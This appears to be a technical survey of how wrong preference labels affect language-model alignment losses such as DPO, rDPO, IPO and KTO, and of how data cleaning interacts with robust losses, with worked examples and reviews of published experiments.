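In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, 20,000 have flipped labels. A filter removes 80% of the flipped pairs and 10% of the good ones, leaving 4,000 flipped pairs and 72,000 good ones. The cleaned dataset has 76,000 pairs, of which 5.3% have flipped labels. The target margins below use a rounded figure of 5%.

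### Target margins before and after cleaning

Suppose that 90% of labels would favour response A over response B if nobody made mistakes. The correct margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Random flips change the share of labels that favour A to

- raw data: q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- cleaned data: q = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The developer chose ε = 0.2 for the raw data and kept it after cleaning. Putting q into the target formula of each loss gives:

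| Loss | Raw data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: σ(z) = q | σ(z) = 0.74, z = 1.05 | σ(z) = 0.86, z = 1.82 |
| cDPO: σ(z) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) | σ(z) = 0.644, z = 0.59 | σ(z) = 0.716, z = 0.92 |
| IPO: z = (2q − 1)/2 | z = 0.24 | z = 0.36 |
| rDPO: σ(z) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | σ(z) = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, z = 2.20 | σ(z) = 0.66/0.6 = 1.1, no solution |

Cleaning moves DPO most of the way to the correct margin. It also brings cDPO closer, but cDPO still smooths labels that now need little smoothing. IPO's margin is on a different scale, where the target without flips would be 0.40, and cleaning closes three quarters of the gap to that target.

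rDPO had the right target before cleaning and has none afterwards. Its formula asks for a probability of 1.1, which no margin can produce. The slope of its average loss is σ(z) − 1.1, which is below −0.1 at every margin, so the loss keeps falling and training keeps pushing the margin up. Resetting ε to 0.05 gives (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.9 and restores the target of 2.20.

rDPO and cleaning are therefore substitutes in their effect on the target. With the right ε, rDPO has a target of 2.20 on either dataset, so cleaning can help it only by making the data less noisy. Cleaning does harm if ε is not updated afterward.

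All the finite targets are positive, so each of these losses would rank A above B on either dataset. This fits Im and Li's result that random flips often leave the ranking intact when training is short. But the size of the target affects how far the model moves. With β at 0.1, raising the target from 1.05 to 2.20 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 100,000.

### An outdated ε

The effect of a wrong ε on rDPO follows a simple rule. Substituting the formula for q into the target gives

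σ(z) − ½ = [(1 − 2ε*)/(1 − 2ε)] · (q* − ½)

where q* is the share without flips. If ε equals ε*, the factor in brackets is 1. In the example it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so every preference ends up half as far again from even odds as it should be. A 60% preference becomes 65% and a 70% preference becomes 80%. Above 83% there is no finite target.

Setting ε too low does less damage. With ε at 0.05 on the raw data, the factor is 0.6/0.9, and the target for the 90% pair is 1.19, which is too small but slightly better than the 1.05 of plain DPO. Guessing low is therefore safer when the flip rate is uncertain, particularly after cleaning. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic-HH and got their best results at 0.1, although hand relabelling suggests that about a quarter of the dataset's labels are reversed.

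Experiments in image and tabular classification test the runaway loss directly. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied label smoothing with a rate r that can be negative. With two classes, cDPO corresponds to r = 2ε, and rDPO corresponds to the negative rate r = −2ε/(1 − 2ε). On Waveform, a small public dataset with two classes, the paper applied the correction for 20% flips to data with different flip rates. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the average loss was 0.22, close to the 0.18 of ordinary training on clean labels. It was −28 when 10% were flipped and −333 on clean labels.

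A runaway loss doesn't always ruin the predictions. On Splice, another of their datasets, a correction meant for 44% flipped labels lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 94.3% with clean labels, but raised it from 80.6% to 84.5% with 40% of labels flipped. On the clean version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, strongly negative rates did no harm. Overconfidence in the right answer does a classifier little harm, but it may harm a language model more, because the margin also determines how far the model departs from its reference.

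Other robust losses can also reduce performance once cleaning has removed the label errors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested two losses that optimise for the worst case among label distributions close to the observed one. The task was to write reward functions that determine which people health workers should prioritise. With no added noise, DPO scored 55.0 and the robust losses scored 40.0 and 35.3. At the lower of two noise settings, DPO scored 45.0 and the robust losses scored 54.8 and 63.9.

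### What the cleaned dataset is worth

Cleaning reduces the number of pairs but improves their quality. The rDPO theorem can be used to estimate the net effect, because it relates the flip rate to the amount of data needed. By that estimate, n pairs with a flip rate of ε* are about as useful as n(1 − 2ε*)² clean pairs. The figures below use the exact flip rates and assume that the developer resets ε each time.

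| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
| Remove flagged pairs | 76,000 | 5.3% | 61,000 |
| Swap flagged labels | 100,000 | 12% | 58,000 |
| Harsh filter | 30,000 | 0% | 30,000 |

Swapping corrects 16,000 labels but makes 8,000 correct ones wrong, in addition to the 4,000 errors that the filter missed. Whether it beats removal depends on how often the filter flags a correctly labeled pair. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, swapping would be worth 71,000 pairs and removal 65,000. The two are equal at a rate of about 8%.

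If the loss corrects for the flips, the harsh filter leaves the developer worse off than no cleaning, even though it produces perfect labels. Plain DPO doesn't correct for flips, so the harsh filter might still be the better choice with DPO.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a loss that treats each label as correct, flipped or a tie, argues that filtering wastes useful signal. The formula roughly estimates how much. After swapping, a third of the 24,000 flagged labels are wrong, so those pairs are worth 24,000 × (1/3)², or about 2,700. A loss that used one flip rate for the flagged pairs and another for the rest could reach about 63,500, which is 4% more than removal. Removal would waste more signal if the filter had fewer false alarms, because a larger share of the flagged labels would be correct after swapping.

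These figures compare upper bounds on error. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better model, and a difference like that between 61,000 and 58,000 is too small to base a decision on. The figures also assume that the filter leaves coverage unchanged. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem, the number of pairs needed rises when the data have less variation along the least-covered feature. If the filter mostly deleted one kind of pair, such as borderline refusals, and cut that variation by more than about 41%, the whole gain from 36,000 to 61,000 would disappear.

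### The errors that a filter misses

The formula also assumes that the remaining flips are random, which is probably false even if all the original flips were random. A filter finds an error when its judge's label differs from the one in the data, so the errors that remain are the ones the judge also makes.

Suppose the judge, perhaps a reward model, is biased toward long answers. The longer answer is better in half of the 100,000 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other half, and wrong labels are equally common in both halves. The judge removes 95% of the wrong labels that favour the shorter answer but only 65% of those that favour the longer one. It also removes 2% of the correct labels that favour the longer answer and 18% of those that favour the shorter one. These rates are invented, but they average 80% and 10%, as before.

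| | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, before → after | 40,000 → 39,200 | 40,000 → 32,800 |
| Wrong labels, before → after | 10,000 → 500 | 10,000 → 3,500 |
| Flip rate, before → after | 20% → 1.3% | 20% → 9.6% |

Before cleaning, half of the labels favoured the longer answer, which was the correct share. After cleaning, 56% do. The filter has removed most of the errors but introduced a bias towards longer answers. With ε at 0.05, rDPO corrects too little where the shorter answer is better and too much where the longer one is. A second pass with the same judge would not flag any new errors.

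This argument is based on how filters work. It predicts the direction of the leftover errors but not how many there are, which depends on how strongly the judge is biased and whether the annotators share its bias.

A filter also tends to miss errors in pairs where preferences are closely divided. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derive a loss that can detect flipped labels. Their guarantee assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign those labels extremely low probability. That is reasonable when nearly everyone prefers response A to response B. If only 60% prefer A, a label for B is unsurprising and gives little evidence of an error. However, a wrong label on such a pair also does less damage.

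### Theories of content-dependent errors

Pan and colleagues point out that most methods for noisy labels assume uniform error rates, although annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate, εₓ. They put it into the mixture loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had set aside:

L = −log[(1 − εₓ)σ(z) + εₓσ(−z)]

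When εₓ is 0, this is the DPO loss. When εₓ is 0.5, the loss is log 2 whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect, as if a filter had deleted it. When εₓ is 1, this is the DPO loss with the label swapped. A filter that keeps, deletes or swaps pairs is therefore a version of this loss correction that limits εₓ to these three values.

Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are accurate, training with their loss on flipped labels has the same best model as training with DPO on clean labels. Those rates are hard to find because the data show only the share q, and many combinations of preference and flip rate produce the same q. If 74% of labels favour A, the true share could be 90% with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped.

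To separate the two, they predict εₓ from features of the pair: the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards, which are β times their log-ratios. They prove that the flip rates converge to the right values if the language model already predicts the true preferences. In practice, they alternate between training the language model and the flip-rate model, so errors in either one affect the other.

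Their features also can't capture the bias in the example above. For each quantity, they use the average over the two responses and the absolute difference, neither of which changes when the responses are swapped. The flip-rate model can therefore learn that pairs with a large difference in length have more errors, but not that the errors favour the longer answer.

Another approach avoids estimating flip rates at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. At flip rate ε*, the average loss is

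(1 − ε*)ℓ(z) + ε*ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε*)ℓ(z) + ε*K

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the loss on the noisy labels ranks any two models in the same order as the loss on clean labels. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε*, so there is no setting for it that cleaning could make outdated.

Nishimori and colleagues extend this to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. They argue that such errors are equivalent to random flips at the average rate, because swapping the order of the responses in a pair also swaps the label. The argument holds for a bias toward whichever response appears first, since the order is unrelated to quality.

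A symmetric loss doesn't help if the model can recognise GPT-4's style. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 40% of pairs, and annotators wrongly prefer it in 45% of the others. It then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 67% of the labels, although only 27% of all labels are wrong. A model that learns from style alone will prefer GPT-4's answers under any loss discussed here, including a symmetric one. Removing random errors wouldn't help, and cleaning the data with a judge that also favours GPT-4's style would make the bias stronger.

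### Labels that agree too well

The first example assumed that the filter can identify a flipped label. A real filter detects only that a label disagrees with its judge. It can't distinguish a mistake from an honest minority preference, so it removes both.

For the 90% pair, 74% of the raw labels are for A and 26% are for B. If the judge prefers A, and the filter deletes 10% of the labels for A and 80% of those for B, 66.6 labels for A and 5.2 for B remain out of every 100 raw labels. A's share is now 92.8%, higher than the true 90%, and DPO's target is log(66.6/5.2) = 2.55, higher than the correct 2.20.

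The filter adds log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 to DPO's target for every pair it treats this way, which distorts near-ties most. A pair for which 60% of people truly prefer A should have a margin of 0.41, but it ends up with 1.75, as if 85% preferred A.

Each further round of filtering raises the target. A second filter with the same rates and independent errors would add another 1.50 to DPO's target for the 90% pair, bringing it to 4.05. A filter that deleted every label for B would leave DPO with no finite target. Azar and colleagues designed IPO for this case, where all the labels agree, and it is the intended result of cleaning. IPO's target is 0.43 after one filter and 0.48 after two, and it never exceeds 0.50.

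IPO keeps the margin finite but doesn't undo the distortion. Its target for the 60% pair rises to 0.35, above the correct value of 0.10. IPO is the safer choice for heavily filtered data if the main worry is the model drifting too far from its reference. It offers less protection if the developer wants the model to show only a weak preference on close pairs.

Under this kind of filter, rDPO corrects in the wrong direction. If ε is reset to 0.05, the share of flips that remained in the first example, the target becomes 3.67. rDPO assumes that flips have pulled the share of labels toward one half, but the filter has pushed it further from one half than it was before the flips. The data now need a little smoothing instead, and cDPO with ε at about 0.03 would return the target to 2.20.

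Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal in classification. If r* is the best smoothing rate on clean labels, they prove that the best rate at flip rate e is

r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

This is positive when e is below r*/2 and negative above it, because random flips already smooth the labels.

Suppose that r* is 0.2, which corresponds to cDPO with ε at 0.1. At 20% flips the best smoothing rate is −0.33, equivalent to rDPO with ε at 0.125. At 5% flips it is 0.11, equivalent to cDPO with ε at 0.056. Cleaning that lowers the flip rate from 20% to 5% therefore changes which loss the developer should use, even though the filter recognises flips well. In their experiments with random flips, strongly negative rates usually won at high flip rates. When the flips in CIFAR-10 depended on the class of the image, positive smoothing did better at a flip rate of 20%, so negative rates may be a poor choice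 when the errors left after cleaning are systematic.

HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic-HH, already has labels that agree this well. Its chosen and rejected responses differ so clearly that a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked 98.9% of test pairs correctly. When Xu and colleagues trained on the dataset without flipping any labels, the win rates over the starting model were 87.0% for DPO, 88.4% for cDPO and 77.3% for rDPO. The formulas predict this order for nearly unanimous labels, where almost any positive ε leaves rDPO without a finite target. On UltraFeedback, where the labels are less clear-cut, the three win rates were within 1.4 points of one another.

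### What follows for KTO

KTO has no ε that cleaning could make out of date. With equal constants and a fixed reference point, its loss for a pair is 1 − σ(u) for the chosen response plus σ(u) for the rejected one. Adding the loss for the swapped label gives 2 for any scores, so KTO meets Nishimori and colleagues' condition. Cutting random flips from 20% to 5% multiplies its average gradient by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 without changing the gradient's direction. KTO should therefore gain less from cleaning than DPO, whose target also changes.

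Late in training, KTO may gain very little from filtering, because the labels it discounts most are also the ones a filter is most likely to delete. This makes the two remedies substitutes. The filter also removes 8,000 good pairs, probably including many hard ones. On the easy pairs that remain, scores soon reach the flat part of KTO's curve, where examples stop contributing. That would add to the risk of underfitting that Ethayarajh and colleagues describe, and it could outweigh the small gain from filtering. This may explain the drop in KTO's score that Yeh and Li measured, but nobody has tested it.

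The balance between desirable and undesirable examples is a less likely reason, because neither deleting a pair nor swapping its label changes that balance. Deleting a pair removes one example of each kind, and swapping its label only switches which response is the desirable one. The balance changes only if the developer removes single responses, which is possible with KTO but not with DPO.

Removing single responses makes sense for pairs in which both responses are bad, because KTO would otherwise treat the chosen one as good. Yeh and colleagues' relabelling put a quarter of Anthropic-HH in this group. Dropping the chosen response from each such pair and keeping the rejected one leaves 75 desirable examples for every 100 undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

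λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With both constants at 1, the ratio has fallen to 0.75. Raising λ_D to between 1.33 and 2 brings it back into range.

Their tests suggest that a small imbalance does little harm if the developer forgets the reset, but a moderate one can do a lot. They varied λ_D on balanced data, which changes the ratio in the same way. At 0.75, the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 50.6, and at 0.5 it fell to 30.5. The reset can also compensate for a much larger imbalance. They discarded 90% of the desirable examples at random, raised λ_D to 13.33, and still got a better 7-billion-parameter model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs.

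But a filter doesn't discard examples at random, and a higher λ_D gives more weight to every remaining desirable label, including the wrong ones. The adjustment works best when the filter has removed most of the bad responses that annotators marked as chosen.

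## Tests on deliberately corrupted data

Researchers test a loss's robustness to wrong labels by reversing a chosen share of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. Most of these tests flip labels at random, and in them rDPO usually beats DPO, as the formulas predict. In the few tests where the flips depend on the content of the responses, some robust losses do worse than DPO.

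### Film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

The best-known test comes from the 2024 paper that introduced rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations of each opening, giving six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to label the better continuation in each pair. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps, and graded the results with the same classifier. SLiC, which Im and Li also studied, is the loss that is flat beyond a margin of 1.

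| Loss | Mean reward, step 200 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The reported standard deviations are near the maximum possible for these means, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or 1. A mean of 0.88 therefore implies that about one in eight DPO reviews was negative.

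Chowdhury and colleagues curated the test data before adding the flips, discarding every pair whose two scores differed by 0.1 or less to remove the near-ties. The classifier labelled all the remaining pairs consistently, so the true share of labels favouring the better review was 100% before the flips and 60% after. At 60%, DPO's target margin is 0.41, IPO's is 0.10, and cDPO's is 0.08 if ε matches the flip rate. rDPO has no finite target. The final rewards follow almost the same order.

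This makes the test favourable to rDPO. A more positive review always scores higher, and the score includes no penalty for moving far from the reference model, so a margin that keeps growing does not lower it. Lowering β might have narrowed the gap between rDPO and the other losses, because the same margin then corresponds to a larger change in the model.

cDPO's poor result also depends on the training method. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then applied reinforcement learning, label smoothing helped. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

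Their dialogue experiment used Anthropic-HH with no added label flips. They measured how often a model's response beat the dataset's chosen response, and reported the percentage improvement over the starting model. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51.20% with rDPO, 45.78% with DPO and 39.16% with cDPO. For gpt2-large, with a different judge, the corresponding figures were 24.32%, 22.20% and 18.34%.

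The comparison slightly favours rDPO, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by testing four values with rDPO and then used the same value for cDPO. It is still useful evidence that rDPO can help with real labels. But nobody knows this dataset's true flip rate, so the result can't show that rDPO did better because it corrected for flips.

### How fast performance falls

Gao and colleagues tested one loss, DPO, across a wide range of error rates. They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations. A much larger reward model defined the correct labels and graded the results. They produced wrong labels in three ways:

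- random flips
- a simulated annotator who errs more often when the two responses have similar rewards
- an imperfect reward model, simulated by adding random noise to each response's score.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only at 50%. Im and Li's theory predicts roughly this pattern, since flipped labels don't change the direction of learning until the remaining signal is no larger than chance variation.

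At equal error rates, the three kinds of error did about the same harm. None of them favours long answers or any other style, however, so the finding provides little evidence about the effect of biased annotators.

Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularisation did not reduce the damage from wrong labels. They raised β, which keeps the model closer to its reference, and separately raised dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both changes sometimes lowered the win rate. cDPO and IPO, which also work by regularising the model, did worst in the film-review test.

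Filtering worked better. Gao and colleagues calculated the large reward model's confidence about which response in each pair was better, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs and still improved the results at every error rate for the simulated annotator and the imperfect reward model. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data. Filtering didn't help against random flips at any threshold.

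That last result is specific to this filter, which removes close pairs without checking whether their labels are right. In the dialogue task, when the simulated annotator got 30% of labels wrong overall, the error rate was 21% for pairs just above the 0.8 threshold and lower for pairs with wider gaps. Random flips are equally common at every gap, so their rate stayed at 30%. A filter that compared each label with the reward model's ranking would have caught every random flip, because the same model had defined the correct labels. The experiment shows that removing close pairs can be worth losing half the data, but it probably overstates the benefit, because real developers have no judge as accurate as this reward model.

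### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, divide noise into bad data points, which are irrelevant or incoherent responses, and wrongly ordered pairs, whose labels are reversed. They argue that DPO can already handle bad data points if β is low enough, and needs a new loss only for wrongly ordered pairs.

They tested bad data points only by adding low-quality text to the earlier training that produces the reference model, and left the preference pairs unchanged. A low β helped because it let the model move further from a poor reference. They did not test pairs in which both responses are bad, though such pairs made up a quarter of the relabelled sample from Anthropic-HH.

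For wrongly ordered pairs they propose Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO":

L = −β′ log mean[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

The mean is over the training pairs. The loss multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(z)^(1/β′) and divides it by the average of that quantity, so pairs whose labels disagree with the model's preference count for less. With a very large β′, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues suggest β′ = 1 as a default, and the loss does not require an estimate of the flip rate.

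At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the same bell-shaped curve as KTO's. A label that the model contradicts at a margin of −3 gets 0.18 times the weight of a pair with zero margin, compared with 1.9 times under DPO. Minimising the loss is also equivalent to minimising the average of 1 − σ(z), which satisfies the symmetry condition of Nishimori and colleagues, so Dr. DPO should tolerate random flips in large samples. Like KTO, it has no finite target for the margin.

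Dr. DPO's name is somewhat misleading, because its formula picks the most favourable dataset that lies close to the observed one, while distributionally robust methods usually train for the least favourable. In the dataset it picks, labels that the model already agrees with are more common, which works well as long as the model is right.

Wu and colleagues tested it by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic-HH with randomly flipped preference labels. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the margin has the correct sign. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

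| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

The accuracy figures fit the theory. cDPO matches DPO, since smoothing shrinks margins without changing their sign, and the two losses that should tolerate random flips do better. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, although its accuracy fell by 7. No theory of label noise predicts that, so small differences in win rate are weak evidence here.

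### Flips that depend on length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, repeated this test with the same model and dataset. They also added a version in which the label flips depended on response length, so that the corrupted labels favored shorter responses. The table shows accuracy.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
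|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

With random flips, Dr. DPO beat DPO at every flip rate. With length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO was 10 points ahead of DPO at a rate of 10%, but 5 points behind at 20% and 7 points behind at 40%. Dr. DPO did worse than guessing when 20% or more of the data had length-dependent flips.

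The random-flip figures for Dr. DPO match those of Wu and colleagues after rounding, so they are probably not an independent check. The length-dependent figures are new, but DPO scores lower at a rate of 10% (51.7) than at 20% or 30%, which suggests that these scores vary by several points by chance. Dr. DPO's fall from 62.1 to 49.2 is still hard to attribute to chance alone.

Dr. DPO's weighting rule may explain this. Suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs, and 20% of all labels are flipped, all in those pairs. Then 70% of the labels favour the shorter answer. DPO would train a model that uses only length towards a margin of 0.85 in favour of the shorter answer, which a clear difference in quality can still outweigh. Dr. DPO doesn't limit the margin in this way, because it gives less weight to the correct labels favouring longer answers as the model's preference for shorter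 ones grows.

This could also explain why Dr. DPO did well at 10%. The loss discounts the flipped labels if the model first learns to recognise quality, but it discounts the correct ones if the model first learns to prefer short answers. Between 10% and 20%, the preference for short answers may have become easier to learn than quality. KTO has a similarly shaped weight and might fail in the same way, but Cho and colleagues did not include it in their noise tests.

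The proposed method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile. To find them in each batch, it shifts the model slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin and measures how much each pair's margin shrinks. This makes each training step take about twice as long as with SimPO, a related loss that uses no reference model.

The fragility score is only a weak detector of wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the flipped share was 30.1% in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% in the fifth with the highest. GAPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does, which may account for some of its advantage when the flips depend on length. When 40% of the labels were flipped, GAPO no longer had an advantage over DPO.

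Xu and colleagues tied flips to the content of the pair in a different way, giving each pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of the two responses. They reversed the label wherever the probability exceeded 0.8, which reversed nearly all the labels in whole groups of similar pairs. As in the film-review test, they began by discarding close pairs, which reduced UltraFeedback from 61,100 training pairs to 42,400.

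For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 10% of labels flipped, rDPO had the highest accuracy at 65.9%, followed by cDPO at 62.6% and DPO at 61.8%. With 40% flipped, rDPO came last at 47.7%, behind cDPO at 53.9% and DPO at 51.9%. The formulas suggest this result, because rDPO strengthens a preference that most labels get wrong, while cDPO weakens it. Llama-3.1-8B produced the same order at 40%, but the three accuracies were less than 2 points apart.

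Their own loss, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, still reached 70.8% with Pythia-1B at a flip rate of 40%. It had an advantage because the flips came from a logistic model of the pair's features, and the loss fits a model of the same form. Real annotators' errors may not follow such a simple rule.

### What a lower flip rate is worth to each loss

These results also give a rough estimate of how cleaning and the loss interact. An ideal cleaning step, which corrected most of the flips and changed nothing else, would reduce flipped labels from 40% to 10%. The last column compares each robust loss with DPO in the same experiment.

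| Experiment | Loss | Accuracy at 40% | Accuracy at 10% | Gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (Wu and colleagues) | DPO | 55.23 | 62.27 | 7.04 | – |
| | rDPO | 57.11 | 62.72 | 5.61 | −1.43 |
| | Dr. DPO | 58.83 | 65.38 | 6.55 | −0.49 |
| Flips by length (Cho and colleagues) | DPO | 52.0 | 51.7 | −0.3 | – |
| | Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 62.1 | 17.2 | +17.5 |
| Flips by features (Xu and colleagues) | DPO | 51.87 | 61.77 | 9.90 | – |
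| | cDPO | 53.93 | 62.57 | 8.64 | −1.26 |
| | rDPO | 47.67 | 65.90 | 18.23 | +8.33 |

With random flips, cleaning and the robust losses look like weak substitutes, though the interactions are small enough to be chance. *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens instead of whole pairs, fits this pattern. Its lead over the strongest method that works on whole responses grew from 0.03 at 20% noise to 0.06 at 40%, so the robust method helped less when there was less noise.

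With content-dependent flips, cleaning strongly complements Dr. DPO and rDPO. Both losses fail when too many errors point the same way, and cleaning removes enough of those errors for the losses to work again. The largest interaction depends partly on DPO's odd score at 10%, but replacing that score with the midpoint of its neighbours, 58.8, still leaves an interaction of +10.4.

A real filter would do less well than this ideal one, especially if its judge shared the annotators' bias.

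### IPO and KTO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes IPO and KTO as more robust to noisy labels than DPO. The experiments only partly support this for IPO. In Wu and colleagues' test, IPO's accuracy was on average about 2 percentage points higher than DPO's, a relative improvement of 3.78%. With 30% of the labels flipped, IPO scored 61.5% and DPO 58.5%.

IPO did less well when the researchers judged the models' text. Without added flips, its win rate was 50.8%, against 54.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations graded by GPT-4, it scored slightly above DPO without added flips and below it at a flip rate of 40%. It also had the lowest final reward in the film-review test. Small targets would produce this combination, because a small margin can have the right sign and still barely change what the model writes.

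The guide's explanation, that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence under IPO, is true of the pair's target margin but not of its weight.

For KTO, the claim seems to rest on theory and general experience. Published tests that deliberately flip labels rarely include KTO, and none of the experiments above do. The nearest evidence comes from Cho and colleagues' main comparison, which used UltraFeedback without added flips. Across four models, DPO beat both KTO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, with scores corrected for length. With Llama-3-Instruct, DPO scored 40.3, IPO 35.6 and KTO 33.1. These results agree with the prediction that DPO does better on fairly clean labels, but they can't show whether KTO would overtake it on noisy ones.

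### What injected flips can and cannot show

When experimenters inject label flips, they know which labels were reversed. In a simulation, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks the pairs each method flags against the list of actual flips. It also compares the results with two ideal cases, training on the true labels and training with exactly the flipped pairs removed. Each method in the simulation also has a validation set with clean labels, which developers seldom have.

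With real preference data, even the true flip rate is uncertain, because the original labels already contain errors. If a quarter of the labels in Anthropic-HH are reversed, as hand relabelling suggests, then flipping another 10% at random gives a true flip rate of 30%, and flipping 40% gives 45%. The experiments above would then cover true rates from 25% to 45%, not 0 to 40%, and an rDPO run with ε set to the injected rate would correct too little.

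The test labels have the same problem. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a perfect model would score 75%, and DPO's score of 63.6% would mean it ranked about 77% of pairs correctly. The true differences in accuracy between the losses would then be about twice as large as the measured ones.

Real errors are also more varied than injected ones. *PORT* tries to make its flips more realistic by concentrating them on close calls, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does the same for labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. *PORT* calls such errors systematic, but they favour no particular kind of response, so they resemble the errors in Gao and colleagues' study more than they resemble a bias toward length. Annotators can also have several biases at once. In the experiments of *BA-DPO* (2026), which models each annotator's bias separately,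 correcting for length left a bias toward a second attribute. Flipping labels also cannot reproduce pairs in which both responses are bad.

Injected flips also don't resemble the errors left in a filtered dataset, which are the ones the filter's judge missed. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing this, since they added errors and then filtered the data, but their judge was perfect and they used only one loss. A direct test would flip labels by a known rule, clean them with an imperfect judge, and train models with at least two losses on the data before and after cleaning.

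## The benchmark that crosses cleaning methods with eight losses

Yeh and Li ran part of that test on real labels. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods and four public datasets. They trained a model with DPO on every cleaned dataset, then repeated the training with seven other losses for two of the methods. The results measure only whether the models trained afterwards gave better responses, not how many errors each method caught, because nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong.

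### Thirteen ways to clean four datasets

The datasets are Anthropic-HH, with 160,800 training pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). The 13 methods use eight ways of finding unreliable data:

- GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, flag the pairs whose chosen response has the smallest lead.
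- VoteAll uses six public reward models and flags a pair only if all six score the rejected response higher.
- VoteMaj, the method in the opening example, needs only four of the same six models.
- Tag-Cmp ignores the responses. A tagging model labels what each prompt asks for, and the method keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, as a measure of complexity.
- Tag-Div uses the same tags but keeps 6,000 prompts that differ from one another.
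- Two more methods measure how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. One looks at the chosen response alone, and the other compares the two responses.

Five of the eight come in two versions, marked R for removing the flagged pairs and F for flipping their labels.

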